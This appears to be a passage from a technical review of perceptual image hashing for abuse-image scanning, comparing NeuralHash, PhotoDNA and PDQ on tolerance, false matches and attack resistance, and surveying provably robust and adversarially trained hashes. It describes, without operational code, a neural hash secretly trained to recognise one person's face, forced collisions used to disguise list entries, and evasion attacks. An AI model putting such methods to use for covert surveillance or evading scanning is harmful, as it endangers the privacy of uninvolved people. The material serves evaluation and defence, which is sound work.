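The study also assumes that each matching photo goes straight to the attacker. Under Apple's plan, a tourist with one matching photo of the Leaning Tower would have remained far below the threshold. An uncompromised second hash would probably have blocked the attack too, since a holiday photo that matches an altered abuse image under NeuralHash would not be expected to match it under an unrelated function. Hooda and colleagues tested neither safeguard.

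### A hash trained to recognise one person

An attacker who supplies the hash function can also hide a second purpose in it. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained deep perceptual hashes that found copies of images as usual but also recognised one chosen person's face. Their attack assumes that a government requires services to use a hash it provides, and that the supplier can see the flagged photos.

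The researchers added photos of faces to the usual contrastive training and treated all pictures of the target as copies of one image. They treated every picture of anyone else as a separate image, even when two showed the same person. The network therefore learned to group the target's pictures together without learning to recognise people in general.

They trained ten of these models, each with 100 photos of a different target person, and compared them with ten ordinary models. The table gives the medians.

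| | Ordinary hash | Hash with hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the target that matched | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| False matches with the target, per million photos of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |
| Edited copies of images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |

Testing only how well the hash found copies would reveal no difference. The hidden function still worked when the network's output was converted to a 256-bit code, at a rate of 66.2%, and under a much stricter match rule, at 65.5%. By contrast, a stricter rule was the main defence against surveillance of a place. One model trained on all ten targets still found 51.3% of their new photos.

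To flag the target, the system needs a list entry close to the code that the target's pictures share. Jain and colleagues found that one such entry was usually enough. They could disguise the entry as an illegal image by using a forced collision to give another picture the required code. In their test, which used dog pictures in place of illegal images, the altered pictures had a median SSIM of 0.98 compared with the originals.

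In the experiment, about half of the photos that matched the target's reference pictures showed the target. Across a whole country the share would be far lower, because any one person appears in a tiny fraction of all photos. If a service scanned a billion photos of people and 100 showed the target, then at the measured rates it would find 67 of those and wrongly flag about 83,000 others. The attacker could then run ordinary face recognition on this much smaller set, but many uninvolved people would already have lost their privacy.

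The false matches might not alert the company running the system, because the altered models' hidden purpose did not noticeably increase the total. With a list of a million images, the ordinary models flagged about 2,870 innocent pictures per million and the altered ones about 2,770. A real service would probably have to use a stricter matching rule.

The experiment is not evidence that NeuralHash contains such a function. Apple says that NeuralHash holds no features taken from abuse images, such as faces, and cannot look for them. But Jain and colleagues show that inspecting a network's normal behaviour is not enough to confirm such a claim, because they found no obvious signs of the hidden purpose in their own network's internal activity. An auditor could easily discover the hidden purpose by running photos of the target through the system, but would have to know whom to test for.

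Both kinds of surveillance use ordinary pictures, taken by visitors to a gallery or by people who photograph the target, and the hash function processes them as its operators intended. In both studies, the attacker uses forced collisions only to hide new entries from the people who check the list. A hash that resisted forced collisions would make the entries harder to disguise, but would offer no protection if those people were cooperating with the attacker. Human review also offers little protection, because the attacker wants to see the photos and may be the one reviewing them.

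## How tolerance to ordinary edits was measured against resistance to attack

Researchers use "robust" in two senses. In image forensics, a robust hash changes little when a picture is compressed or resized. In research on attacks against neural networks, a robust system withstands changes computed to fool it. Steinebach uses "robustness" only for tolerance to ordinary processing, calls resistance to attackers "security", and notes that people often overlook the difference.

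Comparing hashes requires three separate measurements:

- **Tolerance to benign edits** is the share of ordinarily edited copies that still match the original. The remaining copies are misses.
- **Discrimination** is how rarely two different images match. Studies measure it by the rate of false matches, either per pair of images or per upload.
- **Resistance to deliberate change** is how much an attacker has to alter an image to evade a match or to force one.

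Tolerance and discrimination are averages over the pictures and edits in a test. Resistance depends on the most damaging change anyone can find, so tests with ordinary edits can't measure it.

### What the match threshold changes

Suppose a match rule accepts any code that differs from a listed one in at most *t* bits. For an ideal 96-bit hash, the share of random codes that match one entry is

[C(96, 0) + C(96, 1) + … + C(96, *t*)] / 2⁹⁶,

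where C(96, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 96 bits. There is one code at distance 0, and there are 96 at distance 1, 4,560 at distance 2 and 11.3 trillion at distance 10. The table gives the results for several thresholds, along with the chance that an unrelated upload matches something on a list of 300,000 entries.

| Differing bits allowed | Random codes that match one entry | Unrelated uploads flagged, 300,000 entries | Bits an attacker must flip to evade |
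|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁹⁶ | practically none | 1 |
| 10 | 2⁻⁵²·⁵, or 1 in 6 quadrillion | 1 in 21 billion | 11 |
| 20 | 2⁻²⁸, or 1 in 273 million | 1 in 910 | 21 |
| 28 | 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 37,000 | practically all | 29 |

A service can try to stop evasion by raising its match threshold, but this increases the probability of a false match far faster than the size of the pixel change an attacker needs. Raising the threshold from 10 bits to 20 makes a false match 23 million times as likely, while the attacker has to flip only ten more bits. In the white-box tests by Struppek and colleagues, the size of the pixel change grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits flipped.

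Loosening the threshold makes the system more tolerant of ordinary edits and harder to evade, but also worse at telling different images apart and more vulnerable to forced collisions.

The nine-bit rule that Hooda and colleagues used for NeuralHash flagged about 1% of real, innocent photographs, whereas an ideal hash would have flagged about one in 550 billion. They estimated that the rule would still miss most moderately edited copies.

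Which error matters more depends partly on whether anyone can correct it. Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, point out that human reviewers can catch a false match but not an image the system never flagged. But review is expensive and hard to scale, so they expect companies to aim for very few false matches.

### How many bits ordinary edits change

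Struppek and colleagues measured NeuralHash's tolerance on all 1,281,167 pictures in ImageNet's training set. They applied one edit at a time and recorded the average share of hash bits that changed. The table converts these shares to bits out of 96.

| Edit | Mean share of bits changed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Change in saturation | 1–2% | 1–2 |
| Moderate JPEG compression | 2% | 2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | just over 5% | 5 |
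| Shift of 32 pixels across and down | 11% | 11 |
| Change in hue | 10–15% | 10–14 |
| Doubled brightness | 22% | 21 |
| Mirroring left to right | 29% | 28 |
| Rotation by 32 degrees | over 30% | 29 or more |
| Doubled contrast | 37% | 36 |
| Flipping upside down | 37% | 36 |

Reducing brightness or contrast had almost no effect. Cropping and shrinking changed more bits the further they went, in nearly a straight line.

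Struppek and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that Apple trained the network contrastively, mainly on image pairs that differed in colour, so it learned to ignore changes in colour but not in position. Apple published too little about the training to confirm this. The explanation fits the small effect of saturation, but it fits hue less well, and doubling the contrast changed as many bits as turning the picture upside down. They also observed that the hash changed most when an edit removed or added image information, for example by cutting parts off or adding black borders, which accounts for more of the table. Doubling the contrast also destroys information, because it pushes many pixels to pure black or white.

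These averages can't be converted directly into miss rates, which require the whole distribution of distances or a direct count of matches. If compression flipped each bit independently with a 2% chance, 14% of compressed copies would keep exactly the same code. In practice the flips probably concentrate in pictures that lie close to several hyperplanes, so more than 14% of copies would keep their code.

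Judging by the averages, a ten-bit tolerance should absorb most moderate compression, but no usable threshold can make NeuralHash tolerate mirroring. Mirroring changes 28 bits on average, and with a 28-bit tolerance even an ideal hash would flag practically every upload against a list of 300,000 entries.

A service can instead hash each picture a second time after mirroring it. This roughly doubles the false matches, since every upload has two chances to match by accident, but a 28-bit threshold would add far more. Steinebach suggests the same approach for PhotoDNA, which also had no built-in way to handle mirrored or rotated pictures. According to a Microsoft note from June 2023, an update now handles both.

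### A billion wrongly flagged images a day

Jain and colleagues estimated how many images would be wrongly flagged if thresholds were raised to hinder their black-box evasion attack. They measured what share of 500,000 innocent ImageNet pictures matched an image in a list of 100,000 others, and applied that rate to the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. The table gives the number of wrongly flagged images per day at the lowest and highest of three thresholds.

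| Hash | Lowest threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 796 million |
| pHash, real-valued | 18 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 1.1 billion |

The paper's headline figure of more than a billion images a day holds for three of the five hashes at the highest threshold. Even at that threshold, the attack succeeded on practically every image, though it had to make larger changes. The estimate rises steeply near the top of the threshold range. For PDQ, moving the threshold from 85 to 90 of the 256 bits raises it from 130 million to 1.6 billion images a day.

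The estimate assumes that ImageNet pictures without faces match each other about as often as the photos people send do, and that a single match is enough to flag an image. It also assumes that one shared image in 10,000 is illegal, though a rate a thousand times lower gives nearly the same result. A longer list would raise the totals. With 500,000 entries, PDQ's lowest threshold flagged 0.11% of innocent pictures, or about 5 million a day on WhatsApp.

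Jain and colleagues expected the highest thresholds to produce too many false matches in practice. Their estimate is best read as an argument against one possible defence, raising the threshold, rather than as a forecast of what scanning would do. It does not cover NeuralHash.

Their data leave out the most useful part of the range of thresholds. Reviewers who checked the paper's code and data after publication found that duplicate images in ImageNet had been counted as false matches. The researchers removed 8,526 images and repeated the measurements. The false-match rate at what had been their lowest threshold was now zero or close to it, so they dropped that threshold as unreasonable for practical use. This is a strange reason, because a service operator would want a false-match rate near zero. The paper does not measure how many edited copies the hash would miss at that threshold, which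 is the more relevant question.

The researchers used PDQ to find likely duplicates among about 1.2 million pictures and checked them by eye. This search shows the effect of stricter thresholds.

| PDQ distance between the two pictures | Pairs found | True copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 54 bits | 1,404 | 95% |
| 56 to 66 bits | 842 | 18% |
| 68 bits | over 400 | 7% of a sample |
| 70 bits | over 400 | 4% of a sample |

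Up to 54 bits, nearly all of PDQ's matches were real copies. The 65 false matches came from around 700 billion possible pairs, or roughly one per 11 billion. Between 56 and 66 bits, there were 151 more true matches and 691 more false ones. The lowest threshold in the WhatsApp estimate is 70 bits, which is above the range where most additional matches were already false.

These counts can't give PDQ's miss rate, because the researchers looked for copies only among images that one of their hashes had already placed close together. The proportions would also differ on a messaging service, where true copies of listed images are much rarer than duplicates are in ImageNet.

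### Missed copies among celebrity portraits

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel counted misses and false matches on the same pictures. Among their 202,599 celebrity portraits, they identified at least 4,629 that duplicated or closely resembled another and should therefore have matched it. The table shows how two hashes performed on the unblurred portraits.

| Hash | Match rule | Similar portraits missed | False matches |
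|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | Identical codes | 64.7% | 12 |
| PhotoDNA | Distance up to 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
| PhotoDNA | Distance up to 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

For NeuralHash, the paper's own formula and counts give 66.3% instead of 64.7%, a difference too small to affect the argument. The researchers call their miss rates minimums because they may not have identified every similar portrait.

Loosening PhotoDNA's threshold from 150 to 175 matched another 294 similar pairs and added 31 false matches. The new correct matches outnumber the false ones only because the dataset contains thousands of similar portraits. Suppose a service receives a billion portraits a day, keeps a list of 300,000, and one upload in 10,000 is a copy of a listed portrait. At the measured rates, the looser threshold would find about 6,300 more copies a day and produce about 450,000 more false matches. The best threshold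 therefore depends on both the hash and how common listed images are among uploads.

Blurring the portraits produced a similar tradeoff for NeuralHash without any change to the match rule. As the blur went from light to heavy, its miss rate fell from 65.9% to 47.3%, while its false matches rose from 12 to 270. Blur removes the details that distinguish one portrait from another, so pairs of portraits, whether similar or not, get the same code more often. Part of the fall in misses may be an artefact, because heavy blur makes additional portraits look alike, and the researchers counted their matches as correct without raising the expected total above 4,629. When they blurred only the face, NeuralHash produced just six false matches but missed 77.3% of the similar portraits.

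The meaning of these miss rates depends on which images the researchers counted as similar. They included identical images and copies with a different colour filter, but also separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. A hash built to find copies need not match separate photographs, so the 64.7% is not the share of edited copies that Apple's system would have missed. The researchers do not report how many of the 4,629 portraits were of each kind.

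### Steinebach's results for PhotoDNA

Steinebach's tests of PhotoDNA gave much lower miss rates at the same thresholds. He took 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, edited each one with ordinary software, and measured the distance between each original and its edited copy.

| Edit | Copies matched at 150 | Copies matched at 175 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, four levels | 98.7–98.8% | 99.6% |
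| Resizing, three sizes | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Slight crop | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| Moderate crop | 16.5% | 56.0% |

PhotoDNA first shrinks every picture to a 26 × 26 grid, so compression and resizing hardly matter, but cropping moves the content relative to the grid. To match 96% of the moderately cropped copies, the threshold would have to rise to 225, and at that distance the first false matches appeared, for 0.3% of the photographs.

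Image size had a large effect. Steinebach repeated the edits on 40,000 pictures from COCO, a public research dataset, most of them about 60% larger on the long side. He removed the same number of pixel rows and columns as before, so each picture lost a smaller share of its area. PhotoDNA matched 87% of the moderately cropped copies at a threshold of 150 and 95% at 175, up from 16.5% and 56%. Calling a hash tolerant or intolerant of cropping therefore means little without saying what share of the picture was removed.

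Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that their results contradict Steinebach's finding that PhotoDNA misses about 1% of copies at these thresholds. Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Steinebach made every copy from its original with a known edit, while the portraits included separate photographs and copies that other people had edited in unknown ways. His figures are the better guide to compression and resizing, but they probably understate how many copies PhotoDNA would miss on a real service, where people also crop pictures, add text and take screenshots.

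One requirement that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 was to classify at least 99% of abuse images correctly. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that PhotoDNA fails it. In Steinebach's test, PhotoDNA met the requirement for compression and resizing at a threshold of 175 and narrowly missed it at 150. For the moderate crop, it fell far short at both thresholds. Steinebach cites an NCMEC study as claiming that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of copies, with fewer than one false match in a trillion, but he thought those rates unrealistic for edits like cropping.

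### Why a 2026 study found no misses for NeuralHash

*Double Down on Defense*, the 2026 study of eight deep perceptual hashes, reports that unmodified NeuralHash missed none of the study's edited copies, even after cropping and rotation. Three differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 64.7% miss rate on portraits and the many edits that changed NeuralHash's bits on ImageNet.

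The study counted two codes as a match if up to 20% of their bits differed, which allows up to 19 of NeuralHash's 96 bits to differ.

The study tested several strengths of each edit, but its table of misses also covers only the mildest, such as a two-degree rotation or a crop that keeps 90% of each side. Struppek and colleagues found that a one-degree rotation changes about five bits, so most copies rotated by two degrees should stay well within 19 bits. The study did not test mirroring, which changes 28 bits on average.

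Finally, the sample was small, with 50 pictures from each of three datasets. Even if an edit produced no misses among 150 copies, its true miss rate could still be about 2%.

The zero average miss rate is therefore believable for mild edits under a loose rule, but it would not apply to Apple's design. The study also shows that tolerance to edits has little to do with resistance to attack. Under the same 19-bit rule, white-box attacks evaded NeuralHash for all 300 pictures tested, even at the smallest perturbation budget. The study's proposed defence made evasion much harder but raised NeuralHash's average miss rate under mild edits from zero to 7.7%.

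The study found no false matches for NeuralHash either, but it checked only 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures. Such a test could easily miss a false-match rate of one in 1,000 pairs. At that rate, a list of 300,000 entries would flag every upload. A 19-bit rule would also flag more innocent pictures than the nine-bit rule of Hooda and colleagues.

A miss rate is meaningful only alongside a false-match rate. Another hash in the study, C-PDQ, also missed no edited copies, but it matched every pair of unrelated pictures.

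### Which results can be compared

The safest comparisons change one thing at a time on the same pictures. The change in PhotoDNA's results between thresholds of 150 and 175 is sound evidence of a tradeoff, and so is the rise in false matches that Jain and colleagues measured for each hash. Steinebach's results for different edits can be compared within each of his two datasets but not between them, because the two sets' pictures differed in size.

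False-match rates from different studies are comparable if the studies used the same hash, the same match rule and similar kinds of pictures, and removed duplicates. The rates should be per pair, since a rate per upload depends on the length of the hash list. Miss rates are comparable only if the studies applied the same edits at the same strength. The 1.3% that Steinebach measured for compressed copies at a threshold of 150 and the 24.1% for similar portraits do not give a range for PhotoDNA's true miss rate.

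Thresholds for different hashes can't be compared directly, even as percentages. Allowing 20% of the bits to differ accepts about 2⁻³⁰ of random codes for an ideal 96-bit hash, but only about 2⁻⁷⁵ for an ideal 256-bit one. Raising the threshold can also have opposite effects. Twenning and colleagues describe a similarity score that has to exceed a threshold, so raising it makes the rule stricter, while most of these studies use a distance, so raising the threshold makes the rule looser.

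Hashes can be compared fairly if they process the same pictures and each has a stated match rule. On the celebrity portraits, PhotoDNA at a threshold of 150 had fewer misses and fewer false matches than NeuralHash with exact matching. Changing a hash's threshold trades misses against false matches, but one hash can still do better than another on both. PhotoDNA's advantage may come partly from its hash code, which is 12 times as long as NeuralHash's.

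## Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable in principle

The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) states as a general rule that an image hash's robustness and discrimination are inversely related. The measurements fit that rule, but they cover only existing hashes. A better design could avoid the tradeoff unless doing so is mathematically impossible.

### Blending one photograph into another

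Take two unrelated photographs of the same size, A and B, and turn A into B one level at a time. At each step, every colour value that still differs from B's moves one level towards it. There are 256 levels, so the picture becomes B after at most 255 steps. The argument against exact matching has three premises:

1. The hash is useful, so A and B have different codes.
2. Each step is too small to see.
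3. The hash is stable under every invisible change, so pictures one step apart have equal codes.

By the third premise, no step from A to B changes the code, so A and B have the same code, which contradicts the first premise. Rejecting the first premise for every pair would mean giving all pictures the same code, and the second is hard to dispute for a change of one level in 256. The third premise must therefore be false, and at least one invisible step changes the code.

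The tradeoff is unavoidable for any hash compared by exact equality, whatever its length and whether or not it uses a neural network. Equality is transitive, so if each image in a series has the same hash as the next, the first and last also have the same hash. They can still look different, because many invisible differences can add up to a visible one.

Choosing the hash function at random and keeping it secret helps only a little. Whichever function the service draws, either A and B collide or at least one of the 255 steps changes the code. The probabilities of these 256 events must add up to at least 1, so at least one event has a probability of 1/256 or more. That is too high for cryptographers, who want error rates so small that they never matter in practice. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* (Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs of a similar limit for strings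 of bits, where a hash compared by exact equality can't reach a negligible error rate even if nobody is attacking it.

### Where the fragile images are

The blending argument proves that a fragile pair of pictures exists somewhere between A and B, but not that A or B is fragile. In the best case, the first 128 pictures in the sequence would all have A's code and the last 128 would all have B's. The only fragile pictures would be the two in the middle, which are double exposures that hardly anyone would share. Every ordinary photograph could still be far from the nearest point where the code changes.

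NeuralHash is much more fragile than the argument requires. Bhatia and Meng found that its bits flip gradually as one picture is blended into another. If the 48 or so bits that differ between two unrelated pictures each flip once, at a random point, the code would change at about 44 of the 255 steps. The first change would come after about five steps, when the blend is still 98% the starting picture.

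### Matching within a distance

A match rule with a distance threshold is not transitive, so a chain of matching pictures from A to B does not imply that A matches B. Suppose the rule tolerates ten differing bits and the 48 bits flip one at a time along the chain. Every picture then matches its neighbours, but A and B do not match. All three premises can therefore be true together.

At least one existing hash can satisfy these conditions. Jain and colleagues proved that the real-valued version of pHash changes no more than the downscaled 32 × 32 image it is computed from. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of that image by one level moves it a distance of about 0.13. If the matching threshold is higher than that, no such change can stop an altered image from matching the original. Larger changes still can, as their attack showed.

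A scanning service compares each upload with a fixed entry, so its decision must still change from match to non-match somewhere along the blend. If A is on the list, the distance from A's code starts at zero and rises to about 48 bits. Under the ten-bit rule, the match would fail after about 58 steps, when the picture is 23% B and the second photograph is probably faintly visible. Nobody can say exactly when such a picture stops being a copy of A, so a boundary in that region isn't obviously a mistake.

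The threshold therefore removes the logical contradiction, but it doesn't guarantee much safety. An attacker looks for the direction in which the code changes fastest, rather than blending towards an arbitrary second photograph. A looser threshold also produces more false matches, as the measurements on PDQ and PhotoDNA showed.

### When tolerance goes too far

A system can also fail by not responding to changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied this in image classifiers. A classifier is too invariant if it keeps the same label when a small change to an image alters what people see in it, and too sensitive if a small change alters the label but not what people see.

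For a picture *x*, let *ε*\* be the size of the smallest change that makes people put it in a different class. If a network gives the same answer after every change up to some size *ε* larger than *ε*\*, it will misclassify at least one altered picture, because some of those changes are meaningful to people. If *ε* is smaller than *ε*\*, larger changes that people consider meaningless may still change the network's answer. No single value of *ε* avoids both errors when some meaningless changes are larger than some meaningful ones.

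Ordinary measures of pixel change can give the same value to a change in what an image shows and to a change nobody can see. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by an ℓ2 norm of 19, but random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. A network whose output stays the same under every change of that size can't detect the replacement, while the output of a network without that invariance may change when the noise is added.

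Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which researchers had made networks strongly robust. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar-looking example of a different digit and made the original more like it, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label. By this measure, the program changed 37% of its digits and the researcher changed 88%.

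They then tested a network with certified robustness. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, it would give the original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the digits altered by the program, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time, but it agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The proof was correct, but the changes it covered included some that turned one digit into another.

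The tests also showed that making networks more robust worsened this problem. On the program's digits that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a defended network, Binary-ABS. Networks trained to tolerate larger changes agreed with people less often. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped, but networks trained to tolerate large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

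A change of 0.4 is about 100 of 256 levels, which is enough to redraw a pen stroke on a plain background. Budgets for photographs are usually much smaller, and an invisible change can't turn one photograph into another. The experiment therefore shows a risk of large budgets, but it is weak evidence that a hash must become too tolerant if it ignores only invisible changes.

Copy detection also differs from classification in that the meaning of "too tolerant" depends on what the service is looking for. One service may want a photograph of a bird to match its listed original even after someone has replaced the bird with a pineapple, since most of the picture is the same. Another may have listed the photograph only because of the bird, and so would not want the edited version to match.

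### What cryptographers can guarantee

For some simpler kinds of similarity, cryptographers have built hashes that resist attackers who know everything about them. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) sets out the general theory. A property-preserving hash shortens each of two inputs separately to a code, and a second algorithm uses only the two codes to decide whether the inputs have some property, such as being close together. The hash is robust if no attacker with realistic computing power, even one who has the full description of the function, has more than a negligible chance of finding two inputs for which the decision is wrong. This definition rules out both evasion and forced collisions.

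Holmgren and colleagues write that Apple essentially intended NeuralHash to be a hash of this kind for visual similarity. The robustness cryptographers have achieved is for Hamming distance between the inputs, which are long bit strings, rather than between their codes.

Boyle and colleagues began with an easier version of the problem, in which the hash must recognise strings that are clearly close and reject strings that are clearly far apart, but may give either answer in the grey zone between. One of their designs selects many small, overlapping groups of positions in the string and applies a cryptographic hash to each group. Close strings match on most groups, while distant strings differ on many. An attacker would have to find collisions in the cryptographic hash to cause a wrong decision.

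Fleischhacker and Simkin (2021), in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*, removed the grey zone. They represent each string as a set of numbers, where position *i* contributes 2*i* if its bit is 0 and 2*i* − 1 if its bit is 1. The string 101 becomes {1, 4, 5} and 111 becomes {1, 3, 5}. Each set then defines a polynomial that is zero at exactly those numbers. Dividing one polynomial by the other cancels everything the strings have in common:

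(*z* − 1)(*z* − 4)(*z* − 5) / ((*z* − 1)(*z* − 3)(*z* − 5)) = (*z* − 4)/(*z* − 3).

When fewer bits differ, the remaining fraction is simpler and can be reconstructed from fewer values. Each code therefore stores its polynomial's values at a limited number of points, enough to recover the fraction if the strings are close. If they are too far apart, the reconstruction gives a wrong fraction, which a further check at a hidden point detects. The attacker can't prepare for this check without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

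That assumption was new in this exact form. In *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021) replaced it with a well-studied assumption about lattices, and Holmgren and colleagues later produced shorter hash codes. So for Hamming distance, one hash can tolerate every change up to a limit, reject everything beyond it and withstand a white-box attacker, if the underlying assumption holds.

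### The price in length

These guarantees require long codes. Holmgren and colleagues proved that a hash with an exact threshold of *t* differing bits, for inputs of *n* bits, needs a code of at least

log₂ C(*n*, *t*) bits,

where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* of the *n* positions. The proof starts from someone who has the code of an unknown string *x* and another string *y* exactly *t* bits away from it. They flip one bit of *y* and check whether it still matches. If it does, the flip moved *y* closer to *x*; if not, it moved *y* farther away. Doing this for every position reveals all of *x*, so the code must contain enough information to make that possible.

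For pictures, the bound requires a very long code. NeuralHash's input has 3,110,400 bits, eight for each colour value. Flipping the lowest bit of every value changes each value by one level, which nobody would notice, but it changes 12.5% of the bits. A hash that tolerated this would need a code of at least 1.69 million bits, more than half the size of the uncompressed picture, whereas NeuralHash's code has 96 bits.

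Allowing the hash a grey zone, which seems natural for pictures, may avoid the bound. With a grey zone and no attacker, the code's length need not depend on the size of the input or the threshold. Holmgren and colleagues leave open whether a robust hash can match this. They also point out that all known lower bounds apply even without an attacker, so nobody has yet proved that resisting attacks requires a longer code.

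Boyle and colleagues proved that a robust hash requires some cryptographic assumption. With short codes, some inputs that are far apart must collide, so the hash can only make those collisions too hard for an attacker to find.

### No formula for visual similarity

Hamming distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Flipping the lowest bit of every 8-bit colour value changes 12.5% of the bits, and so does flipping the highest, but flipping the highest shifts every value by 128 levels and ruins the picture. A threshold on the number of differing bits has to accept both changes or reject both.

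Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates*, developed the first property-preserving hash based on the size of pixel changes. It sums increases and decreases in pixel values separately. Their proof rules out evasion within the threshold but not deliberate collisions. They also measured how much several edits changed 1,000 photographs. The table gives the larger of the two sums as a percentage of the maximum possible, along with LPIPS, a learned score of visual difference. They treat images with LPIPS scores below 0.2 as similar and those with scores above 0.3 as clearly different.

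| Change | Pixel distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 25% | 1.91% | 0.03 |
| Brightness lowered by 25% | 2.31% | 0.02 |
| Noise from a one-step attack | 1.13% | 0.56 |
| Noise from a repeated attack | 0.82% | 0.45 |

The brightened and darkened copies look almost the same as the originals but are farther from them in pixel distance than the copies badly damaged by noise. Any threshold that accepts the mild edits also accepts the heavy noise. Accepting noisy copies might be acceptable, since they are still copies, but the threshold also has to exclude other photographs. Asghar and colleagues found no false matches among 9,459 pictures at thresholds up to 325,000, but matching the average brightened copy would require a threshold of about 1.5 million.

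The length of the code is again a problem. The code needs about 17 bits per unit of the threshold for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Tolerating a brightening of just one level everywhere would require about 5.2 million bits, more than four times the size of the uncompressed picture. Splitting the picture into blocks makes the method faster and the code shorter, but with the paper's 1,000 blocks, the code would still be larger than the picture.

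A better formula for similarity would help, but it is hard to see where one would come from. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had to rely on written criteria. Prokos and colleagues describe a hash system's comparison function as implicitly defining which images are equivalent. Identifying the system's mistakes requires a standard from outside the hash. If the comparison function were the only definition, the system could never be wrong, and a picture of a dog with the same hash as an abuse image would count as a copy of it.

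Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance between images that always matches human judgment is as hard as the original recognition task. If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a program could classify any new picture as people would by finding the nearest labelled example. The result doesn't show that a good distance is impossible to construct.

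A trained network could supply an approximate distance between pictures, and a property-preserving hash could in theory protect the comparison of the network's outputs. The guarantee would not cover the network's processing of a picture, so an attacker could still alter the picture to produce a wrong output, and the hash would preserve that error.

### How far ordinary photographs are from a boundary

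Geometry sets one limit on exact matching. Two photographs with different codes can't both keep them under every change of up to half the distance between them, because the picture halfway between them would need both codes. Suppose that two unrelated photographs typically differ by 0.3 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Each could then be stable under any change smaller than 0.15, or about 38 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and changes much smaller than that are already visible.

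The white-box attack by Struppek and colleagues changed NeuralHash codes by altering images by typically about 0.0006 per value, some 250 times less than the change in the blending argument. That argument can't explain such a large gap, which comes from how NeuralHash divides up the space of images. A different hash might do better.

There is less room for improvement when a service has to distinguish nearly identical photographs, such as two frames taken a second apart. If the photographs differ by only 0.02 per value, their hashes can't both be stable under changes larger than 0.01. How much this matters depends on how many such pairs a service must tell apart, which can't be determined from theory.

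The distance to the nearest boundary also varies from picture to picture, so researchers have to measure it for many ordinary photographs. A successful attack shows that the boundary is at least as close as the altered picture. If an attack fails, a better one might still cross the boundary within the same distance, and only a proof of robustness can rule that out.

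## Hashes trained to resist attack

Contrastive training teaches a network to ignore edits such as compression and cropping, but not the changes an attacker computes from the network itself. Adversarial training adds those changes. At each step, the training program attacks the current network to find a small alteration of each picture that disturbs the output as much as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. It looks for the parameters that minimise the average, over all training pictures *x*, of

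max loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), taken over all changes *δ* with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*,

where *f* is the network, *y* is the output it should give and *ε* is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight of its 256 levels.

For an image classifier, *y* is a label such as "cat". A hash has no single correct code for a picture, because any 96 bits are acceptable if copies get similar codes and other pictures get different ones.

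### Replacing the missing label

In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained a hash called DINOHash, using a frozen copy of the original network to supply the targets. The frozen copy's codes for the unaltered pictures took the place of labels. The researchers had first tried using codes from the network being trained, but it learned to give every picture the same code. This reduced the penalty to zero and made the hash impossible to evade, but it also made every picture match every other.

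*CgAT* (2022) calculates a "center code" to represent what a picture shows and uses it as the label in adversarial training. *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) sets up a similar min-max problem. Both are designed for image retrieval, which looks for pictures with similar content, not just copies. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) needs no target code because it adds attacks to contrastive training, where the penalty depends only on how close the codes are to each other.

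A hash has to resist both evasion and forced collisions, and protecting against one can weaken it against the other. If a network halved all the distances between its codes while the match threshold stayed the same, an attacker would need a larger change to an image to evade a match, but a smaller one to force a collision.

### Results of adversarial training

Li and colleagues wanted to trace pictures found online back to trusted originals, even after someone had edited them. They assumed a white-box attacker and saved every attacked picture as a JPEG before testing it, so the attack had to survive rounding and compression. The table shows how often a search of more than two million images ranked the correct original first when the query pictures had ordinary edits such as blurring or rotation.

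| Training | Output | Found, no attack | Found, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Real numbers | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | Real numbers | 96.4% | 83.0% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | Bits | 93.5% | 74.7% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | Bits | 89.0% | 80.7% |

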